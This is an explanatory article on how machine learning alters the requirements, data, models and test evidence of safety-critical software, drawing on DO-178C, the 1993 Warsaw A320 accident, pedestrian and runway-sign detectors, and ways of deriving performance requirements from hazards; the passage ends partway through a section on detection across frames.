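# Requirements, training data, models and test evidence: how machine learning changes the artifacts of safety-critical software development

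## What do conventional and machine-learning projects each produce?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that control an aircraft's engines, a car's brakes or a hospital's infusion pump. Companies that build it must produce not only a working program but also requirements, designs, source code, plans and test results, which engineers call artifacts. A regulator or an independent assessor examines these artifacts to judge whether the program can be trusted.

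In conventional development, people write down what the software must do, first in words and then in code. In machine learning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the examples well enough. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), a small study based on interviews with four data scientists, describes this as a change from coding to training. Both kinds of project produce a chain of artifacts that begins with requirements and ends with a program running on a computer, but the artifacts in between differ. An aircraft interlock that programmers wrote by hand and a pedestrian detector that a car maker trains on images will illustrate the differences.

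### The reverse-thrust interlock

Airliners slow down after touchdown partly by using reverse thrust, which redirects air from the engines forwards. Doing this in flight could cause a crash, so an interlock keeps the reversers shut until the aircraft has landed. In the University of York's *The importance of intent*, Rob Ashmore of Dstl, a British defence laboratory, gives the requirement for the whole system as the reversers "should only be available whilst the aircraft is on the ground". Programmers can't code this requirement directly because no sensor directly measures whether the aircraft is on the ground.

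Engineers therefore refine the system requirement into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then refine those into low-level requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) uses the definition from the aviation standard DO-178C, in which a low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from it without further information. The team designs the software architecture, meaning the components and the interfaces between them, at the same time, because a component can have its own requirements only after the team has decided to include it.

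For the interlock the chain might run like this. (The identifiers and wording are invented; the load threshold is the one Airbus used on the A320.)

- System requirement: the thrust reversers are available only while the aircraft is on the ground.
- High-level requirement HLR-7: the software shall unlock the reversers only while the state "on ground" is true.
- Low-level requirement LLR-7.2: "on ground" is true when each main landing-gear strut carries at least 6,300 kg, and false otherwise.

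The code is then almost a transcription:

```
/* Traces to: [LLR-7.2] */
int on_ground(int left_kg, int right_kg) {
    return left_kg >= 6300 && right_kg >= 6300;
}
```

Low-level tests check the function against LLR-7.2, and high-level tests check the assembled program against HLR-7. Each test either passes or fails. For example, the function must return 1 with 6,300 kg on both struts and 0 with 6,299 kg on either strut. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, report that verification by mass testing and review accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. They point out that a check on source code applies to the compiled program only if the developers have also certified the compilation.

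The comment above the function is a trace, a recorded link from one artifact to another that justifies it. An engineer usually looks up the requirement and types the comment in by hand. As Aravantinos and Diehl concede, this falls well short of a proper argument, though it does make somebody think about the justification. Traces are useful in both directions. An engineer who starts from the code may find a function with no requirement behind it, which is either superfluous or, worse, does something nobody asked for, such as an undocumented maintenance override of the interlock. Checking from the requirements may turn up one with no code linked to it, usually because somebody forgot to implement it. Covering everything in both directions is harder than typing the links, because some low-level requirements come from design decisions and have no parent. DO-178C calls these derived requirements,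 and developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

### The V-model and the standards

Engineers often draw this arrangement as a V, known as the V-model. Requirements run down the left arm, growing more detailed until they reach the code at the bottom. Tests run up the right arm, and each level checks the requirements opposite it. DO-178C does not impose a timetable, although many people read the V-model as one. A team may write some code, go back to the requirements and change both, provided that it can show at the end that all the artifacts are consistent with one another.

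RTCA, an American body that drafts aviation standards, issued DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same text as ED-12C. The document sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows they have been met. The US Federal Aviation Administration (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (*AMC 20-115D*, 2017) both recognise it as one acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that airborne software complies with the regulations.

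The assurance level determines how much of DO-178C applies. Engineers set the level according to how severe the consequences of a failure could be. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* lists five levels: A for failures with catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. A catastrophic failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, counts 71 objectives for the most critical software; level E has none.

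Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. At level D, that reasoning rests on two claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements become part of the argument only at level C. A machine-learning project that cannot write them therefore has much less difficulty at level D than at any higher level.

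Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, whose grades, ASIL A to D, run in the reverse order, with D the strictest. Manufacturers assign the grade based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous driving situation arises and how well the driver could still control the car. For conventional code, the artifacts form a similar chain, from software safety requirements through architecture and unit design to code and tests at each level. The artifacts are linked to one another, and higher grades call for more demanding methods. Both standards were designed with hand-written software in mind, and adapting such rules to learned functions is still under way.

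### A correct program and a false assumption

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and had added about 20 knots to the approach speed. The right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left strut compressed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the software kept the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

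University courses use a simplified version of the accident to teach requirements. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gathering Requirements* and lecture slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) describe software that allowed reverse thrust if and only if the wheels were turning. In their account, the wheels slid on the wet runway instead of turning, so the software treated the aircraft as if it were still flying. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives different details. The reversers required both struts to be compressed, with at least 6,300 kg on each, regardless of wheel speed. Only the spoilers had an alternative condition, a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears, but they too deployed only when the left strut compressed. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, water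 did weaken the braking, because the tyres were aquaplaning, probably from the start of the roll.

The lesson survives the correction, and the Carnegie Mellon slides have a compact way of putting it. Let $R$ be the requirement on the world, $S$ the specification that the software implements and $A$ the assumptions that connect the two. The engineers need

$$A \land S \models R,$$

that is, whenever the assumptions hold and the software meets its specification, the requirement holds too. For the A320, $S$ was "unlock the reversers when both struts are compressed" and $A$ was "both struts are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground". The software met $S$. For nine seconds, with the aircraft banked against the crosswind and still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight, $A$ was false. Every trace in such a project can be in order, and every test can pass, because the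 tests come from the same sentence as the code.

The wording of $R$ also matters. Ashmore's version requires that the reversers be available *only* on the ground. This condition held throughout the accident, since the reversers never opened in the air, but the converse, that they be available *whenever* the aircraft is on the ground, did not. The university slides require both by writing "if and only if".

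How much the interlock contributed to the accident is uncertain. The Warsaw commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, because abandoning the landing was justified and still possible. It listed the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual as factors that affected the crew's actions. The commission's own figures suggest that the nine-second delay mattered. The aircraft covered about 755 metres in that time, and at the deceleration it achieved, it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop. The commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override.

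None of this counts as a software error under DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon point out that software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function, which is why the standard depends on a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. That is an impressive record for the conventional chain, but it also shows that the chain is weak at getting the requirements right.

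One remedy is to write the assumptions down so that others can challenge them, as a safety case does. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Rushby recounts that British nuclear engineers developed the structured form in the late 1970s because they had no good way to fit computers into their existing safety documents. ISO 26262 requires a safety case. DO-178C does not, but it mentions such an argument as one way for a developer to justify an alternative method.

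### The pedestrian detector

Ashmore lists crosswinds, aquaplaning and broken sensors as cases that engineers find by considering a requirement's purpose. In the interlock, engineers can add a condition to the code for each case. A learned function has no equivalent line of code to edit, so Ashmore suggests that developers ask how the training data represent each case and how verification addresses it.

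A pedestrian detector, for example, takes an image from a car's camera and returns a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian. It is built by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer. The project still begins with a system requirement (the car must avoid hitting people) and a high-level requirement (the software must report the pedestrians in the image). It also needs an operational design domain, the stated conditions of weather, lighting, place and speed in which the function is meant to work. The next step would be to describe a pedestrian precisely enough to code from, but nobody has such a description. Aravantinos and Diehl divide the rest of the work into eleven steps and name what each produces.

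The team first collects images and preprocesses them, for example by reshaping them or repairing missing values. This produces a raw dataset and the preprocessing functions. Where scenes are too rare or dangerous to film, developers may add artificial ones, a practice called augmentation. Annotators then draw a box around every pedestrian to produce the labelled dataset. Its labels are the project's only record of the right answer for particular images.

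Next the team splits the labelled data into three sets. It uses the training set to fit the model and the validation set to compare versions of the model during development. It doesn't use the test set until it plans no more changes. The word "validation" causes confusion because machine-learning developers use it for a routine check of their own work, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson explain in *Implementing requirements using ML*.

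The developers then choose a model structure, typically a neural network: a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. They also choose a loss function, a formula that gives a number for how wrong an output is. In its simplest form, training searches for the weights $w$ that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

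Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the boxes that the annotators drew on it, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $L$ the loss. The code for $L$ influences everything the model learns but never goes into the car. The same is true of the other settings, which include the algorithm's step size, when it stops, its random seeds, and the versions of software and hardware the team used. Structure, loss, algorithm, settings and tools together form the learning engine. A complete record of it, along with the training set, should determine the trained model uniquely, but Aravantinos and Diehl observe that these details are typically scattered over many files.

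Training produces one new artifact, the weights, which can number in the millions. They are closer to the contents of a memory than to code; the only code is the developers' description of the network's structure. Some techniques apply only during training, such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers switch these techniques off to get the inference model, the fixed version meant for the product. They measure it on the validation set, change the structure or the settings, and train again, perhaps many times. The history of these changes is often the only explanation for the model's final form, so the abandoned versions and their scores are worth keeping. Programmers also write conventional code by trial and error, but a reader can usually follow the finished code without knowing its history.

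The team then runs the model on the test set and records a score. This step replaces the high-level tests, but nobody expects the model to pass every test. A detector might find 97 of every 100 pedestrians, and a programmer can't fix the three misses one by one before release, as they could ordinary bugs. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that the system around the model must be able to tolerate an occasional wrong output. After testing, the developers export the model, link it with ordinary code and compile the result into the executable that runs in the car.

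Vogelsang and Borg quote an analogy between training and compilation, in which code and data together are the source. Two sound practices follow from it, which are to test the data as one would test code and to keep the means to return to an earlier version of the model. The difference that matters most to an assessor is that a compiler has a definition of correct output. Urban and Miné describe CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved that the compiled program behaves as the source does, provided that the source is free of undefined behaviour. No such proof is available for training, because the labelled images do not determine the right answer for an image outside the set.

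Aravantinos and Diehl propose that the training set, the model structure and the learning settings together take the place of low-level requirements and architecture. Others dispute this, and the table marks a cell "open" wherever the equivalence is in doubt.

| Job | Reverse-thrust interlock | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| State what the whole system must do | System requirement | System requirement |
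| State what the software must do | High-level requirements | High-level requirements, with an operational design domain |
| Give enough detail to build from | Low-level requirements and software architecture | Open (candidates: training set, model structure, learning settings) |
| Fix the behaviour | Source code | Open (candidates: hand-written model code, weights) |
| Justify each part | Traces between code and requirements, in both directions | Open |
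| Check the parts | Low-level tests, pass or fail | Open |
| Check the finished software | High-level tests, pass or fail | Score on the test set |
| Run in the product | Executable code | Executable code with the inference model |

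## Which artifact says what a learned function must do?

In conventional development, a programmer writes code from a low-level requirement, such as LLR-7.2, the sentence about 6,300 kg on each strut, and a reviewer later judges the code against it. Nobody can write such a sentence for a pedestrian detector, so researchers have proposed four artifacts to take the requirement's place: the training data, the test data, the complete recipe for training, and the trained model.

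Any substitute has to cope with the fact that a set of examples covers only finitely many inputs, may contain wrong labels, and is consistent with many different functions. Suppose the interlock's engineers had never written LLR-7.2 and had supplied ten thousand labelled readings instead. In every "airborne" example both struts carry 5,000 kg or less, and in every "on ground" example both carry 8,000 kg or more. Any threshold from 5,001 to 8,000 kg would reproduce all the labels, which leaves 3,000 candidates in whole kilograms. A rule that requires only one loaded strut instead of two would also reproduce them. None of the examples has one strut compressed and the other not, which was the A320's condition for nine seconds at Warsaw, so they don't determine whether the reversers should open in that case. A reader of LLR-7.2 can see the word "each" and object to requiring both struts.

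### Training data as low-level requirements

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) contains the proposal closest to DO-178C. Banks and Ashmore reason that training data are an abstract form of low-level requirements because the data determine how the trained algorithm behaves. They exclude the learning algorithm from the comparison because its programmers can write ordinary requirements for it and implement them in code.

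DO-178C has seven checks for low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore worked out what an assessor would have to believe about a dataset for each check to still serve its purpose. They arrived at nine areas of confidence, two of which serve more than one check.

| DO-178C check: low-level requirements are ... | Confidence needed that the training data ... |
|---|---|
| Compliant with high-level requirements | Are sufficient; address both normal and abnormal behaviour |
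| Accurate and consistent | Are correct in form and meaning; are consistent with one another |
| Compatible with the target computer | Are compatible with the target computer |
| Verifiable | Are verifiable |
| In conformity with standards | Conform to standards |
| Traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Algorithmically correct | Relate to that intent; contain no bias; are correct in form and meaning |

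Their example is a fictional drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. This is the same problem as the interlock's, except that the rough ground rules out the usual switch on the landing gear. The high-level requirement is to classify the drone's status as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. A neural network does the classifying. The team records a light aircraft landing on various surfaces and in various weather. Because the number of flights is limited, the team then uses a data-generating tool to turn the recordings into a larger training set.

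If the recorded flights cover only some of the weather that the drone will meet, the data are biased, and the generating tool can amplify the bias. The dataset also needs enough variety as well as enough examples. Where examples are sparse, the team may have to restrict the drone's use until it has collected more. For abnormal behaviour, Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to include the failure of any one sensor, such as a height reading of 100 feet while everything else indicates a landing, but unreasonable to include three sensors failing at once.

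Checking the data for consistency can reveal a fault in the system's design, as a good review of written requirements sometimes does. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, stray reflections may make the altimeter read high while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The inputs then look like flight, but the label is "landing". The label is correct, so changing it would make the data worse. The four inputs don't contain enough information to distinguish landing from flight, and the remedy may be another sensor.

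Banks and Ashmore conclude from their mapping that the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The mapping shows that none of the seven conventional checks has dropped out, which is a slightly different claim. It can't show that a dataset satisfying all nine areas specifies the function. Salay and Czarnecki had already denied this in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), arguing that a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not even represent the possible inputs. Training doesn't verify anything either, because a trained model is correct by construction on its own training examples, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm.

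Banks and Ashmore concede much of this. They accept that no one can specify the exact behaviour in low-level requirements, and they attribute it to the data, the learning algorithm and the model's structure together. "Determine" was therefore too strong a word for what the data do. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) makes a more modest comparison, giving data a role somewhat like that of binary code. The comparison fits in at least one way, since people can't recover the intended behaviour by reading either item by item.

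### Test data as the requirements specification

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who work at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, treat test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. Teams commonly split one pool of images into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how well either represents conditions on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues want the developer and the customer to agree on the test data at the start, based on the conditions in which the product will operate. The developer then builds training data that will make the model perform well on that test.

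Their example combines a distribution of conditions (40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights) with a separate table of error rates for each condition. By day, the model may mistake up to 10 per cent of pedestrians for vehicles and up to 20 per cent of vehicles for pedestrians. By night, both limits are 15 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they are enough to work out what a test set of 10,000 images would have to contain. The distribution doesn't specify the mix of road users, so the counts below assume that each image shows either one pedestrian or one vehicle, and that half show each.

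| Condition | Images | Pedestrians taken for vehicles, at most | Vehicles taken for pedestrians, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 4,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 |
| Fine night | 3,000 | 225 of 1,500 | 225 of 1,500 |
| Rainy day | 2,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Rainy night | 1,000 | 75 of 500 | 75 of 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 of 5,000 | 900 of 5,000 |

The counts show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Every row allows errors on 15 per cent of its images, so a model that misclassified 400 pedestrians and 200 vehicles on fine days, the reverse of what the customer asked for, would also meet a target of 85 per cent accuracy. Pooling the conditions also hides failures. A model could misclassify 150 pedestrians on rainy nights, twice the limit, and still stay within the total of 600 by making only 125 such errors on fine days.

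Many functions could pass this test, but high-level requirements also normally allow many different programs, as HLR-7 does. The finite number of examples is a more serious limitation. A test set supports only a statement about rates, and only for conditions that somebody thought to include. Kuwajima and colleagues mention CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer-vision algorithms, as a starting point for finding these conditions. However, each new attribute multiplies the number of conditions, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024.

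Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a detector that finds a pedestrian the annotator missed is marked wrong. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that developers should suspect the label when a model's answer is marked wrong but the model relied on the part of the image where a person would look. This is sensible advice, and it implies that someone has to overrule the test data when they conflict with what the function is for.

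Daniel Berry, a requirements engineer at the University of Waterloo, agrees that whatever the test data test is implicitly a requirement. But in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a specification also needs measures, criteria for acceptable values, and information about the context of use. In his hypothetical example, the same scores on the same data are acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another. A program searches for stop signs in 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one. It returns 400 images, of which 190 are correct, so it has found 95 per cent of the signs, but fewer than half of its answers are right. If people then check the 400 images to assemble a training set, the program has saved them from searching all 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, and the false alarms would cause needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions.

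A recent form of the proposal includes some of what Berry asks for. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams building on large language models increasingly write their requirements as "golden" datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, which they keep under version control and run throughout the system's life.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) also ranks test data above training data, in aviation. For the paper's runway detector, a quality or certification team holds the test set and the developers never see it. It argues that an applicant for certification must be able to trace the test set and the model. Tracing the training data is good internal practice but may matter less to the certification authority, since many different models could come from the same data.

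### The complete recipe for training

Aravantinos and Diehl start from the DO-178C definition of a low-level requirement. In machine learning, a training framework such as PyTorch takes the programmer's place. They therefore replace the low-level requirements and the architecture with everything the framework needs: the training set, the model structure and the learning configuration (their term for the loss function and all other settings).

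If engineers could refine the high-level requirement into an architecture and low-level requirements, they could divide the problem into parts and program each part by hand. Developers use neural networks for functions on which this approach has failed, as it did for decades in computer vision. This gap in the requirements therefore comes from the function, not the network. A network trained to imitate a known table of correct outputs would not have it.

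The examples alone allow many functions, but the recipe also includes the structure and the settings, so it should lead to a single one. In the strut example, a developer might choose a model that can only compare the lighter of the two loads with a threshold. That choice would decide between "both struts" and "either strut", and the training algorithm would then select one of the 3,000 thresholds. But nobody would have decided, on grounds of safety, what should happen at Warsaw. Wrong labels are also part of the recipe, so a faithful repeat of the training reproduces their effects.

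Developers can produce the function from the recipe, but reviewers can't use the recipe to check that the function is correct. A learning rate, for example, contains no information about pedestrians, so nobody can judge a detector's output against it. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that low-level tests therefore disappear, and they look for justification instead in records of why the engineers made each change. Kuwajima and colleagues come close to the same position. They call training data a large but indirect part of the design specification, and they too want developers to record the structure, settings and seeds so that others can reproduce the training.

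### The trained model as the low-level requirements

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) moves training out of the software project. Engineers train the network during system design, then give the programmers the finished model. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so the programmers can translate it directly into source code, perhaps with an extra written requirement for the library that multiplies matrices. The precedent is DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers build an executable model of the design and derive the code from it. The written requirements the engineers used to develop the model count as the high-level requirements.

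Of the four proposals, this one fits the DO-178C definition most literally. The three facts about examples don't apply to it either, since a trained model is a single function that gives an output for every input and contains no labels. But it makes every mistake in the model a requirement, so if the network mistakes a cyclist for a lamp post, correct code must do the same. The proposal therefore depends on evidence that the model itself meets the high-level requirements, and reading millions of weights can't provide it.

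At level D, developers don't need to produce most of this evidence, because DO-178C sets no objectives there for low-level requirements. They don't have to show that these requirements are accurate, comply with the high-level requirements or can be traced. They still have to test the executable code against the high-level requirements, which they can do in the ordinary way. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network can't meet the traceability objectives, but argue that this doesn't matter at level D.

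In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues moved to the next level up, examining 23 further objectives for a level C system that recognises airport signs from an aircraft's camera. They met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the model instead of the executable code. For the remaining 5, which include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and measuring how thoroughly the tests cover them, they relied on the system's architecture. They added a second network with a different structure, trained it on images from a different flight simulator, and had a different person develop it. A monitor suppresses the output whenever the two networks disagree too much. This arrangement allows the system to reach level C with networks that each have to reach only level D. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had recommended a similar arrangement for cars in *An Analysis of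 ISO 26262* (2017), because they thought better training data alone was unlikely to reduce errors enough for the strictest grades.

The draft aviation standard ED-324 refines the idea of handing over the model by placing a separate document, the Machine Learning Model Description, between training and implementation (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*). The description defines all the operations in the network and how they fit together. It omits the loss function and the learning rate, which matter only during training. The draft covers functions whose failure would be major or minor (levels C and D).

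With such a description, developers can split the evidence in two. Let $f(x_i)$ be the correct output for example $x_i$, $\hat f_1$ the trained model and $\hat f_2$ the version that runs on the aircraft. Then

$$\max_i |f(x_i) - \hat f_2(x_i)| \;\le\; \max_i |f(x_i) - \hat f_1(x_i)| + \max_i |\hat f_1(x_i) - \hat f_2(x_i)|.$$

Suppose a distance estimate may be wrong by at most 1 metre and the trained model's worst error on the dataset is 0.8 metres. The implementation may then differ from the trained model by up to 0.2 metres on those examples. Programmers can measure this difference without labels, because they are comparing two programs. But if the two versions must agree exactly, the description has to be very detailed. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The description must therefore fix the order of the additions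 and even how the hardware carries them out. For this reason, Valot and colleagues propose several levels of agreement, from the plain mathematics to identical bits.

### Rival answers or different layers?

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. DO-178C groups low-level requirements and architecture together as software design, so when Kuwajima and colleagues call training data a design specification, they place it roughly where Banks and Ashmore do. Aravantinos and Diehl also place the rest of the training recipe there. The trained model belongs to a later stage. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes how the draft aviation standard separates these layers. Engineers use the system's requirements and operational design domain to define a narrower domain for the learned part, then develop the dataset from that narrower domain. They design a model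 to meet the learned part's own requirements, refine it into one or more model descriptions, and implement those on the hardware.

Each proposal therefore suits a particular user. An engineer who must repeat the training needs the complete recipe, and a programmer who must implement the trained model on an aircraft needs an exact description of it. The nine areas are useful to someone reviewing the training data. An assessor deciding whether to accept the function is best served by the kind of test data that Kuwajima and colleagues propose, with Berry's criteria and context attached. However, none of these artifacts establishes the right answer for an input that nobody has labelled. That leaves only the high-level requirement, which relies on vague words like "pedestrian".

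In the runway-sign project, Dmitriev and colleagues class datasets as high-level requirements, whereas Banks and Ashmore class training data as low-level requirements. This is a real conflict with practical consequences at level D, where DO-178C requires developers to verify that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent but sets no such objective for low-level requirements. Taken literally, the runway-sign classification means that a level D project would have to check its training images under DO-178C, while under Banks and Ashmore's it would not. Under the 2021 proposal, the software standard would not cover the images at all, because training happens before the software project begins. Any requirement to review them would have to come from the rules for the system as a whole.

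## How are requirements written for a function nobody can specify in full?

Developers can't define "pedestrian" precisely enough to code from, but they can still write down a good deal about a pedestrian detector. A set of requirements might look like this (the wording and numbers are invented):

- Operational design domain: town streets by day and night, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain but not in snow.
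- Performance: in each of these conditions, the detector finds a pedestrian in the car's path in at least 90 per cent of frames.
- Robustness: frost on the lens does not lower this rate unless it would also stop a person from recognising the pedestrian.
- Forbidden outputs: no object carries the labels "pedestrian" and "vehicle" at once.
- Fallback: if snow begins to fall, the car slows down and hands control back to the driver.

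None of these requirements defines a pedestrian, yet an assessor with labelled images could check them all. The performance requirement is the weakest, although its number makes it look the most solid. Its weakness appears when someone tries to derive that number from a hazard.

### Where the function has to work, and what happens elsewhere

An operational design domain limits what the developer promises, but something must then detect when the car leaves the domain. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies, and the subject came up in all seven. Several interviewees said the system must detect both that a domain applies and that it has stopped applying. Each detection needs its own accuracy requirement.

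*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same thing. A diagnosis service must not return a diagnosis when the quality of an image falls outside the domain. To make this testable, the developers have a small neural network score each image for blur, and the service abstains when the score exceeds 0.35. The blur network then needs its own requirements, one of which is that the score of a blurred image must stay above 0.35 even if every pixel changes by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. This requirement, robustness to a stated disturbance, is precise enough for a mathematical proof.

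The model will still make mistakes inside the domain, so the rest of the system has to tolerate some of them. To arrive at "reasonable requirements" for each component, one of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described running several algorithms on several sensors in parallel, so that all of them are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. A tracker, which remembers objects from earlier frames, can also keep track of a pedestrian through a short gap in detection. Both safeguards allow looser requirements for the detector, but only if the mistakes don't all happen together.

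### Outputs that can never be right

Developers can write rules that forbid certain outputs without knowing the right answer. The manifesto *Machine learning with requirements* describes a set of 22 driving videos with 243 such rules, written in logic, about which of 41 labels may occur together. For example, a traffic light can't be both red and green, and it can't move. When researchers trained six models on the videos in the ordinary way, at least 89 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold they set for reporting a label.

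The manifesto's medical example is predicting a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period can't be lower than the risk over a shorter one, but developers often train a separate model for each period, and nothing keeps the predictions consistent. On records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, logistic regression and random forests each gave about 20 per cent of patients a lower risk for a longer period at least once. Neural networks and XGBoost, another common method, did so for more than 99 per cent. The method with the fewest violations was also the least accurate at five years, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

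Rules can also span time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) includes the rule that a car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame must also exist in the previous frame. A detector whose output flickers would break this rule.

These rules are easy to check, and some methods build them into a network so that it can't break them. But most errors don't violate the rules, and a detector that never reports a pedestrian would still satisfy them all.

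### Human eyesight as the standard

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used human vision to set how much image disturbance a detector should withstand. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. They chose eight disturbances that could cause hazards, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and measured the visible damage to each image on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 people then saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not a car".

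A statistical test located the point at which people's accuracy began to drop, which was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random shifts of colour. Up to that point, the model must meet two requirements. It must be at least as accurate on disturbed images as on the originals, and it must give the same answers as before the disturbance as consistently as it does under barely visible changes. Developers can check the second requirement without labels.

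None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some came close, such as ResNet50, a widely used network whose accuracy fell only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent under random noise. Another model's accuracy fell by eight percentage points when the contrast changed in low-resolution images. Hu and colleagues weren't surprised, because nobody had trained the models on the full range of disturbances that people tolerate.

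This is an attractive way to set an otherwise arbitrary limit, but the limits don't transfer well to other kinds of images. On the low-resolution images, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. The accuracy requirement is also relative, so in Hu and colleagues' three-image illustration, a model satisfies it by getting one image in three right both before and after a change of brightness. Someone still has to specify how accurate the model must be on unaltered images.

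### From a hazard to a number

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a figure for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Aviation practice gives failure probabilities to hardware but deliberately not to software, where engineers rely on a rigorous process to find and correct errors. Pai assigns a probability to the learned component because, over the range of images it will meet, it gives wrong answers at some long-run rate. The derivation goes like this:

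1. The safety assessment classes a faulty warning as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out for signs. The regulations allow a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which works back from a failure to its possible causes, divides this allowance among the components. Missed signs receive 0.0004 per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, leaving 0.0002.
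3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system must be able to detect a sign 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react and then needs about 20 metres to stop, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection. The detector processes 12 images in that time.
4. The system confirms a sign when the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails when the detector misses 7 or more.

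If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The formula gives 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds $p$ down to 0.1, which gives about 0.00005, and so requires the model to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images. The derivation covers only missed signs. Pai concedes that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic, and leaves robustness to later work.

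The independence assumption is a bigger problem. The 12 images come from one camera within about a second, so they look much alike. Low sun that hides the sign in the first image probably hides it in the twelfth too. If the misses always occurred together, a detector that misses 10 per cent of images would miss one sign in ten completely, which is 500 times the allowance.

Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, but says the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic sequences. Such testing would show that a detector with clustered misses fails the original requirement of 0.0002 per sign. It doesn't justify the 10 per cent figure, because the same detector would meet that figure exactly.

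### One detection in five frames

For example, a car's braking system may need to detect a pedestrian in at least one of five frames. If the detector misses 10 per cent of frames, the chance that it misses all five depends on how the misses are distributed.

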